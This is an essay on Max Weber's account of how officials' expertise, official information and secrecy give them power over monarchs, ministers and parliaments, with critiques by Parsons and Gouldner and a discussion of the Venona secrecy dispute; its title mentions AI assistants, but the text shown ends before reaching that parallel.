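# Max Weber on officials' knowledge and secrecy as power over their political masters, and the parallel with AI assistants

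## Weber's Germany and what he meant by officials and masters

Max Weber (1864–1920), a German sociologist, argued that officials tend to get the upper hand over the political masters who have the formal right to command them. By an official (*Beamter*) he meant a trained, appointed and permanent administrator who carries out other people's decisions. A political master may be a monarch, a minister, a parliament or the electorate. Weber thought officials had the advantage because they are trained experts, while on most questions of government the master is a dilettante, by which he meant a layman and intended no insult.

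Weber came from the Prussian city of Erfurt and, by his own account, from a family of officials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces his fame to his theses on the rationalization of Western life and the Protestant roots of modern capitalism, and notes his avid interest in politics. He pursued that interest mostly as a commentator. *Max Weber and the Theory of Modern Politics* (Beetham, 1974) quotes a letter he wrote in 1920, when he was resigning from the national committee of the German Democratic Party, saying that a politician has to make compromises but a scholar must not.

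### The texts

Weber's argument about officials has two main sources, which are very different kinds of writing. The bureaucracy chapter of *Economy and Society* is sociology. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, date the draft to 1910–14 and describe it as unfinished and unrevised. Weber's widow, Marianne Weber, published the book in 1921–22, after his death. The chapter presents an ideal type, Weber's term for a model that deliberately exaggerates certain features so that researchers can compare real cases with it. The model does not describe an actual ministry or recommend one.

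The other source is a wartime polemic, *Parliament and Government in Germany under a New Political Order*. It began as five articles that Weber published in the *Frankfurter Zeitung*, a liberal newspaper, between April and June 1917. He reworked them into a pamphlet, which trouble with the censor delayed until 1918. The pamphlet describes officials in a real state, among parties and monarchs, whereas *Economy and Society*, as Beetham points out, treats bureaucracy largely in isolation from politics. But Weber warns at the outset that he does not claim the authority of a science, and readers should take that warning seriously, because he wanted a stronger parliament and chose his cases to support that aim. He covered much of the same ground in a lecture after the war, *The Profession and Vocation of Politics*.

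### The constitution he attacked

Weber was writing about the German Empire, whose constitution came into force on 4 May 1871. The introduction to *Constitution of the German Empire*, an online edition from German History in Documents and Images, calls the constitution a mixture of monarchical and democratic elements. The democratic element was the Reichstag, a parliament elected under universal male suffrage. Laws needed the consent of both the Reichstag and the Bundesrat, a council of delegates appointed by the member states' governments. The emperor appointed the chancellor, who chaired the Bundesrat and did not need the Reichstag's confidence to stay in office. The emperor could therefore fill the highest posts with career officials, and by Weber's account men of that type had governed Germany since 1890.

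The Reichstag could refuse money, vote down bills and pass non-binding motions, but it had no power to investigate, since it could not question officials under oath or demand their files. Weber called the result "negative politics". A parliament that can only obstruct confronts the administration as a hostile power, and the administration tells it as little as possible. Officials come to see the deputies who are supposed to control them as "impotent grumblers and know-alls", and voters and deputies come to see the officials as a caste of careerists and bailiffs.

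The last sentence of Article 9 of the constitution also forbade anyone to sit in the Bundesrat and the Reichstag at the same time. A party leader who accepted one of the leading government posts therefore had to give up his Reichstag seat and lost his hold on his party. Weber thought this produced a minister with neither the expertise of a career official nor the influence of a member of parliament. It also left the party without a leader. Weber's recent example was a deputy named Schiffer, whose entry into the government had just given control of his party to its heavy-industry wing.

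One newspaper contributor defended the rule by arguing that the two seats were logically incompatible, because Bundesrat members voted on instructions and deputies voted by conviction. Weber replied that district administrators sat in the Prussian parliament under a standing duty to represent government policy, and the same newspaper did not object. He added that a statesman who could not obtain instructions he believed in ought to resign anyway. Weber acknowledged that repealing the sentence would not bring in parliamentary government and would only allow an able politician to hold office and lead a party at once.

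### What Bismarck left behind

Weber blamed Otto von Bismarck, chancellor until 1890, more than the wording of the constitution. Between 1867 and 1878 Bismarck was allied with the National Liberals, a party Weber considered talented and unusually easy to work with. Bismarck broke the party because he could not tolerate any independent power.

The quarrel over the army budget shows the method. The National Liberals wanted to settle the army's peacetime size in each annual budget, as a technical matter, while Bismarck wanted it fixed for seven years at a time. In 1887 he dissolved the Reichstag over whether to fix it for three years or seven, although all the bourgeois parties had already accepted the troop numbers. Three years later the government introduced a new army bill anyway. The quarrel let Bismarck persuade the emperor that the liberals were hostile to the army, while their own voters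 blamed them for giving away parliament's control of the budget.

When Bismarck fell in 1890, he left a parliament without power and a public that had lost the habit of judging policy. Conservative writers said that the Reichstag deserved its weakness because its members were mediocre. Weber argued that the members were mediocre because the Reichstag was weak. He thought people with an instinct for power went where decisions were made, which in Germany meant the banks, the cartels and the great industrial firms. The chancellorship went to people who had learned to administer. Weber took as "practical proof" the case of Georg Michaelis, an official of rare abilities who became chancellor in July 1917 and was gone by November. One chancellor's failure in the middle of a world war proves little, though it fit what Weber had written shortly before. The constitutional arrangement ended on 28 October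 1918, when reforms took effect that made the chancellor dependent on the confidence of the Reichstag.

### What makes someone an official

Weber used "bureaucracy" to mean a way of organising work that he found in ministries, armies, political parties, churches and large firms. The chapter from *Economy and Society*, excerpted in the anthology section *Theoretical Genealogies*, sets out its features. Each office has a fixed competence: rules assign it certain duties and the powers to carry them out. The offices form a hierarchy in which the higher supervise the lower but do not simply take over their business. Officials work from written documents, which the office keeps in its files. They have specialist training, give the job their full working capacity and apply general rules they have had to learn. They are appointed by a superior rather than elected. Sager and Rosser quote a further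 list from the same book, in Keith Tribe's translation, which adds a fixed salary, usually a pension, and a career with promotion by age or performance.

Sager and Rosser report that critics have called such lists inconsistent and unconnected. The criticism has some force if the list is meant as a definition, but a few of the features connect well in the argument about power. Because each office has a fixed competence, every case of a given kind goes to the same office. The files preserve what the office did with earlier cases, and the career keeps the official at his desk while ministers come and go. After some years the office has more experience in its subject than any newcomer at the top can match, without anyone having to plan it.

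The master also cannot do without the office. Weber thought the power of the trained official "absolutely unbreakable" once established, because a modern population depends on his work for even its basic needs. He thought abolishing private business would make matters worse. The separate bureaucracies of state and industry can at least work against each other, but nationalisation would merge them into a single hierarchy, with no outside authority to appeal to.

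On paper, the official is thoroughly dependent. He owns nothing that he works with, whereas the feudal knight brought his own weapons and provisions to war and could take them home again. Weber compared the modern official to a factory worker, because the money, equipment and materials of his job belong to the organisation and the political master controls them. The official also has no voters to support him, and his promotion depends on his superiors.

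### Obedience and responsibility

An official's professional ethics also bind him. Weber thought officials have to decide independently, organise and show initiative, sometimes on large questions, and he ridiculed the idea that they only do routine work while the leader gets the interesting tasks. They differ from politicians in what they answer for. An official who thinks an order is wrong can and should object, but if his superior insists, he must carry it out "as if it corresponded to his own innermost conviction". Weber regarded this as a point of honour as well as a duty, whether the superior was a public authority or an assembly. Whoever gave the order remains responsible for it. Weber said in the later lecture that the whole apparatus would disintegrate without this self-denial.

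A politician who behaved in the same way would deserve contempt. He will often have to compromise, giving up something less important for something more important. But on what matters most he must be able to tell his master, whether a monarch or the people, "Either you give me this instruction or I resign". If he is refused and stays on anyway, he is what Bismarck called a "clinger" to office. He is personally responsible for his policy and cannot pass that responsibility to anyone else. His work consists of conflict and winning allies. He learns to do both by fighting for a party in parliament and in the country, and competing for promotion in a ministry is no substitute for that experience.

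Beetham collects cases in which Weber saw German governments fail because officials were doing a politician's job. Emperor Wilhelm II made a series of public interventions in foreign affairs, from the Kruger telegram to the *Daily Telegraph* interview, which in Weber's view helped to build a world coalition against Germany. Members of the government tolerated or even prompted these interventions, and nobody resigned when they backfired. When workers went on strike during the war, German officials looked up the rule, which might forbid negotiation with strikers, and announced it, while the British government looked for a compromise that would keep workers behind the war effort. The strikes are the better illustration because the coalition against Germany had many causes, and a few honourable resignations in Berlin might not have prevented it.

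Weber thought the German bureaucracy the best in the world for integrity, education and conscientiousness, and his criticism was not an attack on the officials' character. In a 1909 speech, which Beetham also cites, he said that America, France and Britain had been more successful in foreign policy with partly corrupt officials than Germany had been with its morally impeccable ones.

Beetham distinguishes two meanings of "rule by officials" in Weber. In the broad sense, officials rule every modern state because citizens deal with them and submit to them in daily life. Weber thought this was inevitable. His narrower term, *Beamtenherrschaft*, applies where officials occupy the leading posts or where they settle policy because the person formally in charge is too weak to do so. Germany suffered from this, and Weber believed that a state with proper political leadership could escape it.

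### How an obedient official can dominate

Officials are supposed to carry out even the orders they disagree with, but they can still dominate their masters, partly because real officials fall short of this code. Beetham shows that Weber knew this. The Prussian bureaucracy claimed to stand above party, but it recruited almost exclusively from conservative social groups and defined the interests of the state accordingly. Its conservatism and its interest in its own power gave its officials a motive to steer their masters.

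Weber's claim would hold without them, however. Suppose a minister asks a wholly loyal official what can be done about a failing railway. The official describes two workable courses, with what each would cost and what the law permits. The minister chooses one, and the official carries it out exactly. The official has disobeyed no order, but he has determined which courses the minister considered, and the minister cannot tell whether there was a third. The minister keeps the formal right to decide, but much of the real authority, meaning effective control over the decision, belongs to the official, who may not have noticed that he was exercising it.

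Weber saw the monarch as the extreme case of a master who depends on his officials. Without a strong parliament, a king can check his officials' work only through the reports of other officials, and so "everything goes round in circles". Because he can dismiss his leading minister whenever he likes, he believes he governs in person, but the officials exercise power under cover of his name without having to answer for it. Changing the minister doesn't help, because the new one reads the same reports.

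One Reichstag deputy, the left-liberal Eugen Richter, knew enough to gain power over officials. He was unpopular even within his own party, but Weber thought his unequalled knowledge of the budget made his position unassailable. Richter could work out where the War Minister had spent every penny, down to the last canteen, and officials in that part of the administration told Weber that they admired him for it, even though it annoyed them. He had the same weak constitutional powers as every other deputy. If a layman could gain such a hold over a ministry through hard work alone, the officials' advantage had to lie in what they knew, their ability to keep it secret, and parliament's lack of any right to find out.

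## Why the official knows more than the master

Weber traced the official's power to two kinds of knowledge. In the wartime pamphlet (translated in *Political Writings*), he defined technical knowledge (*Fachwissen*) as whatever a person acquires through specialist training. An engineer has it about bridges, and a lawyer about statutes. Official information (*Dienstwissen*) consists of the concrete facts that determine how an official handles a particular case, which he can get only through the administrative apparatus.

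A master who lacks technical knowledge can look for it outside the ministry. A deputy may happen to be an engineer, or have a friend who is one. Weber regarded such help as a private matter and a piece of luck that could never replace a formal hearing, in which a parliamentary committee takes evidence from experts under oath and can summon the responsible officials. No one outside the ministry can supply official information. To get it without depending on the official's goodwill, the master has to read the files, inspect the site or question the people involved. The Reichstag had no right to insist on any of this. Weber concluded that it was condemned to amateurism because it lacked expert hearings, and to ignorance as well because it lacked access to the facts.

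Lacking expertise is a different handicap from lacking information. A retired general in parliament might know all about artillery but not know how many shells the army has left. A schoolteacher in the same parliament might find out the number but not know whether that many would last a week or a year.

Technical knowledge also includes knowledge of how the office works. In the excerpt in *Theoretical Genealogies*, Weber treats an official's knowledge of the rules as a special expertise, made up of law and administrative or business management. An outside engineer can therefore check a ministry's calculations without knowing whether the ministry has the legal power to order the work.

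### One decision from file to signature

An invented case shows where each kind of knowledge matters. A small town has eleven cases of typhoid, and the district physician suspects the waterworks. He sends a report to the ministry of the interior, where the registry passes it to the section for public health. An official there must decide whether to answer the report himself, as he does with most reports, or prepare it for the minister. He remembers two earlier reports from the same town and finds them in the files, so he prepares the new one for the minister. The minister will therefore have a decision to make only because of official information.

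The section sends for water samples. A bacteriologist on the staff finds that the count is high enough to explain the outbreak. This takes technical knowledge, and any good university laboratory could repeat the test. But the file also contains a note that the samples were taken the day after a storm, when the river always runs dirty. A professor who received only the figures might read them correctly and still be wrong about the town's usual drinking water.

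A lawyer then works out that the minister may close a waterworks in an emergency but can't force the town to borrow money for a new one. The section drafts a memorandum giving the minister two options. He can close the works and have water brought in by cart, or he can press the town to build a sand filter, which would take two years. The official considered a pipe from the neighbouring town but left it out, because letters in the file show that the neighbour refused to sell water six years ago. The mayor who refused has since retired, but nobody in the section has had any reason to notice.

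The head of the section cuts eight pages to one, and a sentence saying that the count could explain the outbreak, although the samples were taken after heavy rain, becomes "the water is contaminated". The minister reads the page along with thirty others, asks how long the filter would take, and signs an order to close the works as soon as another supply is in place. He has made a real choice about how much expense and inconvenience the town should bear for its safety. The officials then decide when the other supply counts as in place.

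Suppose the minister had his own professor of hygiene. The professor could tell him whether the bacterial count was dangerous, and might know of a better filter, but he wouldn't find out about the storm or the neighbour's refusal. If the minister instead had the whole file and a free weekend, he would find out about both, but he wouldn't know what the count meant or whether a storm could explain it. He needs both technical knowledge and official information, and he has only ten minutes for the matter. Lack of time is a separate limit, which Weber acknowledged in the case of parliament. He expected its workload to keep its committees from undertaking vast studies.

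Weber wrote that a permanent under-secretary always has an advantage over his minister in the department's business, in England as much as in Germany. This is often so even when the minister is a former specialist official. Such a minister still has his training but no longer handles daily cases, which suggests that training alone does not make him the official's equal. The official can have this advantage without deceiving the minister, and Weber thought he should have it, because nobody can understand the technical means to a political goal without specialist training. But setting the goal required no expertise, and Weber did not think specialists should determine policy merely because they were specialists.

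The typhoid case shows how hard it is to separate means from goals. The word "contaminated" contains a judgement about how much risk the town should tolerate, which belonged to the minister, even though it sounds like a laboratory finding. Weber wrote that any question, however technical and however far down the hierarchy, can become politically important. If so, a minister cannot reserve the political questions for himself, because he depends on his officials to tell him which ones they are.

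### The master as dilettante

In the bureaucracy chapter of *Economy and Society*, which Hans Gerth and C. Wright Mills translated in *From Max Weber* (1946), Weber generalized the claim, arguing that any political master dealing with a trained official is a "dilettante" facing an "expert". He applied this to hereditary monarchs, absolute or constitutional; popularly elected presidents; aristocratic councils that recruit their own members; parliaments that can vote a government out, whether their electorate is narrow or wide; and a whole people with the right to propose laws, vote on them in referendums and remove officials.

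The people belong on this list despite having so many weapons, because these weapons let them command and punish but don't help them find anything out. Voters can reject a law on drinking water in a referendum without learning anything about the water.

Removing officials, or electing them, has the same weakness. According to the excerpt in *Theoretical Genealogies*, voters are laymen who can judge an expert's qualifications only by his work once he is in office. Parties tend to choose candidates more for their service to the party boss than for their competence. An elected official also owes his position to voters or party bosses, so his superiors have less control over him. Weber thought electing subordinate officials usually made a large administration less expert and less precise.

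A people of many millions includes more bacteriologists than any ministry employs, so "dilettante" fits a king better than an electorate. But Weber's remark about deputies with engineering friends applies here too. The bacteriologists' knowledge is scattered among private persons, and it helps the people as a master only if some procedure brings it into the decision. Even then, the people would have only the technical half of what they need.

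### Absolute and constitutional monarchs

Weber thought the absolute monarch was "in a certain sense" the most powerless of all political masters, because his information comes solely from the bureaucracy. A constitutional king has given up some of his formal powers, but people in his country criticise the administration more or less in public. He hears of failures that his officials have not reported, and he can compare their account with what he hears. Weber thought such a king very often has more influence on the administration than an absolute ruler does, provided he is in agreement with a socially important part of the population.

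Weber's example of an absolute ruler was the Russian tsar, who could seldom achieve anything lasting if it displeased his bureaucracy and hurt its power. Each ministry came directly under him. Weber approved of the French writer Leroy-Beaulieu's description of the ministries as satrapies, after the provinces of ancient Persia, whose governors were often nearly independent. The ministries fought one another with intrigue and voluminous memoranda, and the tsar, as a dilettante, was helpless against these. His advisers were eager to expose each other's mistakes, but competition between experts helps a master only if he has some means of judging who is right.

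Constitutional government created a new difficulty for the monarch by placing all officials under a prime minister, who saw everything before it reached the throne. Wilhelm II fought this principle in his conflict with Bismarck but, according to Weber, soon had to withdraw. The king and the bureaucracy also acquired a common interest in keeping party leaders out of power. A king who acts on that interest loses parliamentary support, and Weber considered him powerless against his own officials without it. The constitution therefore does little for a monarch except to the extent that it gives him a source of information his officials do not control.

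### Frederick the Great and the serfs

The best-known case in the chapter is Frederick the Great, who ruled Prussia from 1740 to 1786. He issued scornful decrees on abolishing serfdom, which bound peasants to an estate and obliged them to work for its lord. Weber says the decrees failed because the official mechanism "simply ignored them as the occasional ideas of a dilettante".

Weber identified no particular decree, province or official, so his claim about the decrees is an assertion without evidence. There is also a strong competing explanation. Noble landowners depended on the labour of serfs and stood to lose by abolition, whatever anyone in Berlin knew. An official who came from a landowning family, or who worked with such families every day, had a reason to let the order lapse that had nothing to do with expertise. Frederick also didn't need an expert to discover that his decrees had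 failed, since any traveller could have told him that the peasants were still working for their lords. Even if ignorance can keep a master from noticing disobedience, it does much less to explain why he tolerates disobedience he can see.

Weber himself supplied the material for this competing explanation a page later. He observed that a modern monarch can usually replace inconvenient officials, because others are always waiting for promotion, and that officials without property cannot afford to risk their posts. Only officials from an influential social group whose support he believes he needs can permanently paralyse his will. Weber's example was the *Kanalrebellen*, or canal rebels, Prussian officials who had voted in parliament against a canal that Wilhelm II wanted. Their strength came from their class, and Weber did not suggest that they knew more about canals than the emperor did.

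Both explanations may be true, because a landowner's interests give an official a motive for obstruction, while his knowledge of local tenures gives him excuses that the king can't check. Comparing noble land with the crown's own estates, where the king was the landlord and no nobleman stood to lose his serfs, could show which mattered more. The obstacle was probably the officials if the decrees failed equally on both, and the landowners if they failed mainly on noble land. Weber did not make this comparison. His example shows that a king could give an order and be ignored, but not whether knowledge had much to do with it.

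### Being indispensable is not the same as having power

Weber explicitly rejected the idea that officials are powerful because a modern society cannot function without them, although his own remarks about their "unbreakable" position can suggest it. If being indispensable were decisive, he argued, slaves, who were at least as indispensable as modern officials, should have held power wherever they did the work and free men thought labour dishonourable. He made the same argument against socialists who measured the political strength of the working class by the economy's need for workers.

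Because everyone needs the bureaucratic apparatus, it survives a change of masters and will work for anybody who gains control of it. An enemy who occupies the country only has to change the top officials. The others carry on because everyone, including the enemy, has a vital interest in their doing so. Bismarck had made his ministerial colleagues completely dependent on him, yet when he left office he was surprised to see them continue undismayed, as if someone had merely exchanged one figure in the machine for another. Weber also observed that the French administration had stayed essentially the same through every change of regime since Napoleon. Staying in office in these cases did not mean that the officials had chosen the policy.

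The argument from slavery overlooks the power that indispensable people can gain by threatening to stop work, provided they can organise and survive the stoppage. Slaves faced violence if they tried it, so their weakness does not prove that the threat is always empty. Weber nevertheless thought that officials would seldom use it, because a professional official depends on his office for his entire livelihood and shares with his colleagues an interest in keeping the administration running. His advantage over the master must therefore come mostly from knowing things the master does not. A slave-owner could see for himself whether the slaves had ploughed a field, but the minister in the typhoid case could not see that there had been a third option.

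Weber also left open whether the power of bureaucracy was growing. Bureaucratic organisation was certainly spreading through every modern state, but that did not settle how much weight a bureaucracy could win for "its own opinions" (in the later translation in *Theoretical Genealogies*) in a given society. Governments were consulting economic interest groups and outside experts, bringing in lay representatives, and setting up parliaments and occupational associations. All this seemed to run against the bureaucratic tendency, and Weber left it to another chapter to discuss whether it really did.

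In almost the next sentence he called the power position of a fully developed bureaucracy "overtowering". In Gerth and Mills's translation, this power is always overtowering under normal conditions. In the later translation by Guenther Roth and Claus Wittich, it is always great and, under normal conditions, overtowering, which leaves more room for exceptions. Weber did not contradict himself in either version, because officials can have a large advantage over their masters without that advantage increasing. Also, "overtowering" describes the ideal type of a mature bureaucracy facing its master, while the open question concerns actual states, in which landowners, parties and firms have power too.

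Still, "overtowering" is a stronger word than the argument supports. Weber showed that officials know more than their masters. How much power they gain from this depends on whether the master has other sources of information and how easily he can replace the official. Weber's remarks on constitutional kings and propertyless officials imply that both vary a good deal. He also did not say what conditions were normal, so a defender of the claim could dismiss any weak bureaucracy as abnormal.

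### Where businessmen know more than officials

Weber made one exception to the official's superior knowledge. Private interest groups know more about business than officials do. A manufacturer who miscalculates loses money, and perhaps his firm, while an official responsible for an error in published statistics suffers no direct economic consequences. Secrets are also safer in a firm's books than in the files of a public authority. Weber concluded that governments can influence a capitalist economy only within narrow limits. Their measures often have unintended effects, or better-informed businessmen find ways to make them useless.

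The exception supports the general argument, because the official loses his advantage when someone else knows more about the facts of the case. A ministry may employ an excellent chemist, but the dye manufacturer knows what each of his dyes costs to make. Even a well-trained official facing the manufacturer is in much the same position as a minister facing an official.

Weber's point about losses is the weaker part of the explanation. Only some mistakes lose a firm money, so the threat of losses gives a manufacturer a strong reason to know his costs but hardly any reason to know what his waste does to the river. An official who has been collecting complaints from downstream may know more about that. The exception is best read as covering a firm's knowledge of its own affairs, not of everything the firm affects.

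Weber listed government consultation with business among the developments that appear to limit bureaucracy, but a few pages later he predicted that bringing in interest groups as advisers would increase its power. The two remarks are consistent if knowledge strengthens whoever receives it. Bismarck planned a national economic council as a means of power against parliament, although he would never have granted the Reichstag a right to investigate for itself. When the majority rejected the plan, he complained that it wanted to keep officialdom from becoming "too prudent" in order to protect parliamentary power. By Weber's reasoning, the deputies had understood the plan well, because the council would have added the businessmen's knowledge to the officials' own without giving parliament any.

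### Did Weber confuse expertise with office?

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons made the most influential objection to Weber's account, arguing in a footnote that Weber had lumped together two essentially different types of authority. The footnote is in his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1947), an English translation of another part of *Economy and Society*. Parsons pointed out that Weber called bureaucratic administration "essentially control by means of knowledge" but took as his model the legal power of an office, backed by coercion.

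Parsons used the examples of a doctor and a company treasurer to distinguish technical skill from the authority of office. A doctor in private practice holds no office in Weber's sense and can't compel anyone, but patients usually follow his orders because they believe he has skills which they lack and will use them for their benefit. The treasurer has the power to sign cheques for large sums, but nobody supposes that he is better at signing cheques than the bank clerks who cash them. His authority comes entirely from his position. Parsons added that professionals who work together in organisations such as universities, hospitals and law firms tend to form a "company of equals" rather than a strict hierarchy. He thought Weber had missed this by overemphasising coercion. He also granted that people in high office usually are more able in some respect than those below them, and that the two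 kinds of superiority are hard to separate.

Alvin Gouldner, another American sociologist, reached a similar view in *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954), which examined a single factory in the light of Weber's theory. The factory had a few rules that hardly anyone enforced, until a new manager brought in close supervision and formal discipline. *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996) quotes Gouldner's verdict that Weber's bureaucracy was "Janus-faced". On one side people obey because discipline requires it, and on the other because they regard the rule as the best known way of reaching some goal. Gouldner therefore distinguished rules that serve managers and workers alike, such as safety rules, from rules that entitle one group to punish the other, such as a ban on taking company property home. He also found rules that both groups ignored.

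The distinction has proved useful. Adler and Borys review decades of research on written procedures. Some studies found that procedures alienated employees, and others found that they reduced stress. Adler and Borys argue that researchers had measured how many rules an organisation had and paid too little attention to whether the rules helped people do their work or forced them to comply. They are less satisfied with Gouldner's explanation, which makes the type of rule depend on whether the two sides' interests conflict. They think the type of rule often affects whether those interests conflict.

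The objection is largely right as a criticism of Weber's general theory of bureaucracy. A treasurer's signature and a doctor's advice work differently, and a theory that attributes both to "knowledge" doesn't explain either very well. But Parsons and Gouldner were asking why people obey their superiors, whereas the dilettante argument is about how officials influence theirs. An official has no authority of office over his minister and can't give him orders or discipline him, so any power he has over the minister must come from something else, and confusing the two types of authority cannot account for it.

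Weber's distinction between technical knowledge and official information, which a person has because he holds an office, answers a further part of the objection. As Parsons said, expertise and office are separate, but Weber's argument depends on the fact that holding an office also gives a person knowledge. Parsons's example of the treasurer illustrates this. The treasurer signs cheques no better than a bank clerk does, but he sees every payment, and he may be the only person in the company who knows that it will run out of money in March. The directors can dismiss him whenever they like, but they don't know that they have a reason to until they see the accounts.

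Parsons's distinction exposes a weakness in Weber's picture of the ministry itself. Weber thought that superiors controlled and criticised the lower ranks, and that control broke down only at the top, where the administration met its political masters. This assumes that the higher official knows enough to judge the lower one, but formal rank does not guarantee knowledge of the case. In the typhoid story, the head of the section had authority over the man who kept the file, but he had not read the correspondence with the neighbouring town. He relied on his subordinate's summary, as the minister would later rely on the section head's.

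## How official secrecy adds to that advantage

Officials can also withhold what they know deliberately, unlike in the typhoid case, where the note about the storm was dropped unintentionally as the file moved up to the minister. Weber thought every bureaucracy does this to increase the advantage that its knowledge already gives it. Official information becomes an official secret (*Amtsgeheimnis*) when the administration claims a right to withhold it from outsiders. In the wartime pamphlet, Weber called turning information into secrets the officials' most important instrument of power, and the concept of the official secret "merely a device to protect the administration from control".

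Sociologists define a secret as something that one person intends to withhold and that someone else may want to know, as Riese (2021) explains in *Enclosing executive secrecy*, a study of the German parliament. By this definition, the neighbouring town's letters, forgotten in the ministry's file, become a secret only when a newspaper asks why the ministry hasn't arranged a pipe from next door and the ministry replies that its correspondence is confidential.

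After that reply, the newspaper cannot point out that the ministry is relying on a refusal from six years ago. Secrecy also keeps outside experts from seeing the file, so they can't check the ministry's technical work. A deputy who raises the matter in parliament has to accept whatever answer he gets, and Weber thought administrative chiefs often answered in a way that insulted the nation.

Secrecy can also make information seem more valuable than it is. Riese cites the sociologist Georg Simmel, who thought it a typical error to assume that everything secret is important. An official can exploit this error by hinting at confidential reports he never has to produce. He can also choose which secrets to release. Weber complained that during a political crisis in January 1918, minor courtiers leaked internal discussions of high policy to the press for party-political reasons.

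Weber gives three short examples of concealment in the bureaucracy chapter. Prussian church authorities threatened to discipline pastors who showed anyone the reprimands they had received, because those pastors would be to blame for making criticism possible. The Persian shah's accountants turned budgeting into a secret doctrine and wrote in a secret script. Prussia's official statistics generally included only what could not harm the aims of the officials in power. Weber documented none of these examples. Supporting the claim about statistics would require comparing what the officials collected with what they published. The church case is more persuasive because the authorities stated their reason themselves.

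### Secrecy the work requires

Weber thought some official secrecy was legitimate. Diplomats cannot negotiate entirely in public, and armies have to conceal their most important measures, especially as war becomes more technical. Private firms hide their plans from competitors, and German trade policy led the government to keep production statistics secret. In each case, an outside opponent could use the information against the organisation. Weber added that any conflict with outsiders strengthens whoever is in power, so officials benefit even from secrecy that their work requires.

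He thought officials extended secrecy far beyond these areas because it served their power. In the translation in *Theoretical Genealogies*, he calls the official secret bureaucracy's "specific invention" and says bureaucracy defends few things so fanatically. A ministry that hides its negotiating position from a foreign government is protecting the negotiations, but it is probably protecting itself if it hides the cost of last year's failed negotiations from parliament.

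However, Weber's general claim that secrecy has no objective justification outside external conflict cannot be right. The typhoid file names eleven patients, and the ministry should keep their names confidential even though no foreign power or competitor wants them. Riese treats the interests of third parties as a separate justification for secrecy, covering citizens' personal data and information that companies or other states have supplied. Weber acknowledged part of this in the pamphlet, where he wanted to protect firms' technical secrets from publication by a parliamentary inquiry.

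Outsiders also find it hard to tell which kind of secrecy they are dealing with. When an official predicts that disclosure would be dangerous, they can't test the prediction without seeing the information. Even on national security, the prediction may be wrong. Riese cites researchers who argue that publishing a weakness in, say, a country's defences can help citizens and local authorities deal with it, since attackers may already know of it. The sociologist Lewis Coser argued that secrecy about military strength can make war more likely, because a state that underestimates its opponent may risk a fight it would otherwise avoid.

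### How ignorant officials want parliament to be

Weber wrote that a bureaucracy naturally prefers a badly informed and therefore powerless parliament, but only as far as parliament's ignorance is compatible with the bureaucracy's own interests. A war ministry that wants money for new guns will tell deputies that the old ones are worn out, but it may still conceal how much it wasted on the last order. Frequent and detailed reports to parliament are therefore weak evidence that a ministry is open, since they may contain only what helps its case.

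One English translation makes this passage harsher than Weber's German. He wrote that the bureaucracy fights parliament's attempts to inform itself "aus sicherem Machtinstinkt", which Roth and Wittich translate as "out of a sure power instinct". *Weber*, a commentary in Harper's, prints the German beside a translation that has the bureaucracy "motivated by a pure lust for power". But *sicher* means "sure" or "unerring" here, and an instinct for power is a feeling for what will strengthen or weaken one's position. An official can have that feeling without craving power. The mistranslation turns a claim about how officials respond to a threat into one about their character, which Weber generally admired. Just before this, though, he had attributed unnecessary secrecy to the bureaucracy's pure interest in power, so he was not excusing them.

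Two other changes in the Harper's version affect the argument. Weber began by saying that officials use secrecy to increase the superiority of the professionally informed. The translation has only "the superiority of its position", which loses the connection between secrecy and knowledge. It also says that officials welcome parliament's ignorance where this "coincides" with their interests, which suggests that they prefer an ignorant parliament only when its ignorance helps them. Weber's word was *verträglich*, meaning "compatible", so on his wording they prefer an ignorant parliament unless its ignorance harms them.

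Weber also believed that officials would gain from more publicity. Because the German public never saw the problems they had to solve, it could not appreciate their achievements and kept making the same sterile complaints about bureaucracy. If he was right, the officials' instinct for secrecy was less sure than he claimed, because it protected them from criticism but also kept them from earning the public's respect.

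### Did the Army keep Venona from Truman?

Weber's remarks on secrecy mostly concern what officials keep from parliaments and the public, but officials may also keep secrets from the head of their own government. In *Secrecy* (1998), Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an American senator and sociologist who drew on Weber's account, argued that the US Army never told President Harry Truman about Venona, its project to decrypt Soviet intelligence telegrams.

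Army codebreakers began work on Venona in 1943. By the end of 1946 they had read part of a message listing scientists who worked on the atomic bomb, and over the following years the decryptions helped the FBI identify Soviet agents, among them the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Meanwhile President Truman was dismissing the public accusations of espionage. In August 1948 he agreed with a reporter who called the congressional spy hearings a "red herring". Soviet intelligence had learned of the project by 1949 at the latest, through an employee of the Army's codebreaking centre and through Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who was spying for Moscow. If Moynihan was right, Truman still did not know about it.

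His main evidence was an FBI memorandum of October 1949. It describes a dispute between Admiral Earl Stone, head of a new military codebreaking agency, and an Army general, Carter Clarke. Stone wanted to inform the president and the director of the CIA, and Clarke objected strongly. They took the question to General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Bradley sided with Clarke and said he would take personal responsibility for informing the president if the contents required it.

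The memorandum is good evidence that senior officers thought they were entitled to decide what the president should know, but weaker evidence that he never found out. It is an FBI record of Clarke's account of what Bradley had said, and Bradley had left himself free to tell Truman later. Robert Louis Benson and Michael Warner, who edited the official collection *Venona* (1996), found no definitive evidence that anyone had briefed Truman. They inferred from his public statements that he either never heard of the project or did not grasp its importance. But he might have denied the accusations for political reasons, or to protect the source, even if he knew of the project.

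The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr proposed a narrower version in *Venona* (1999). They thought that Bradley probably did withhold the project from Truman, because he feared White House leaks, but that Truman received much of the substance in reports from the FBI and other agencies. These reports did not reveal that the information came from decrypted Soviet messages, so on this account Truman could not tell how much to trust them. He distrusted the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, and could easily have thought they were exaggerated.

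Jerrold and Leona Schecter rejected Moynihan's claim altogether in *Sacred Secrets* (2002). They relied heavily on Oliver Kirby, a former codebreaker, who recalled that Truman had known about the work since 1945. Kirby was speaking decades later, and in 1945 the codebreakers had not yet read the messages that mattered most. Truman might have heard that the Army was trying to break Soviet codes without learning what it found. Haynes and Klehr's version fits the documents best, though a single record of a private briefing could overturn it.

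Even their version shows a difficulty in Weber's division between necessary and unnecessary secrecy. Codebreaking obviously requires secrecy, but the Army's reason for hiding it from Moscow did not automatically justify hiding it from the president. Whether a secret is justified depends on whom it excludes as well as on what it contains. Bradley could argue that a leaky White House endangered the source, but Truman could not reply because he did not know the secret existed. Political theorists call this a "deep" secret. When a secret is "shallow", outsiders know that something is being withheld and can at least ask for it.

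### How much secrecy is unnecessary

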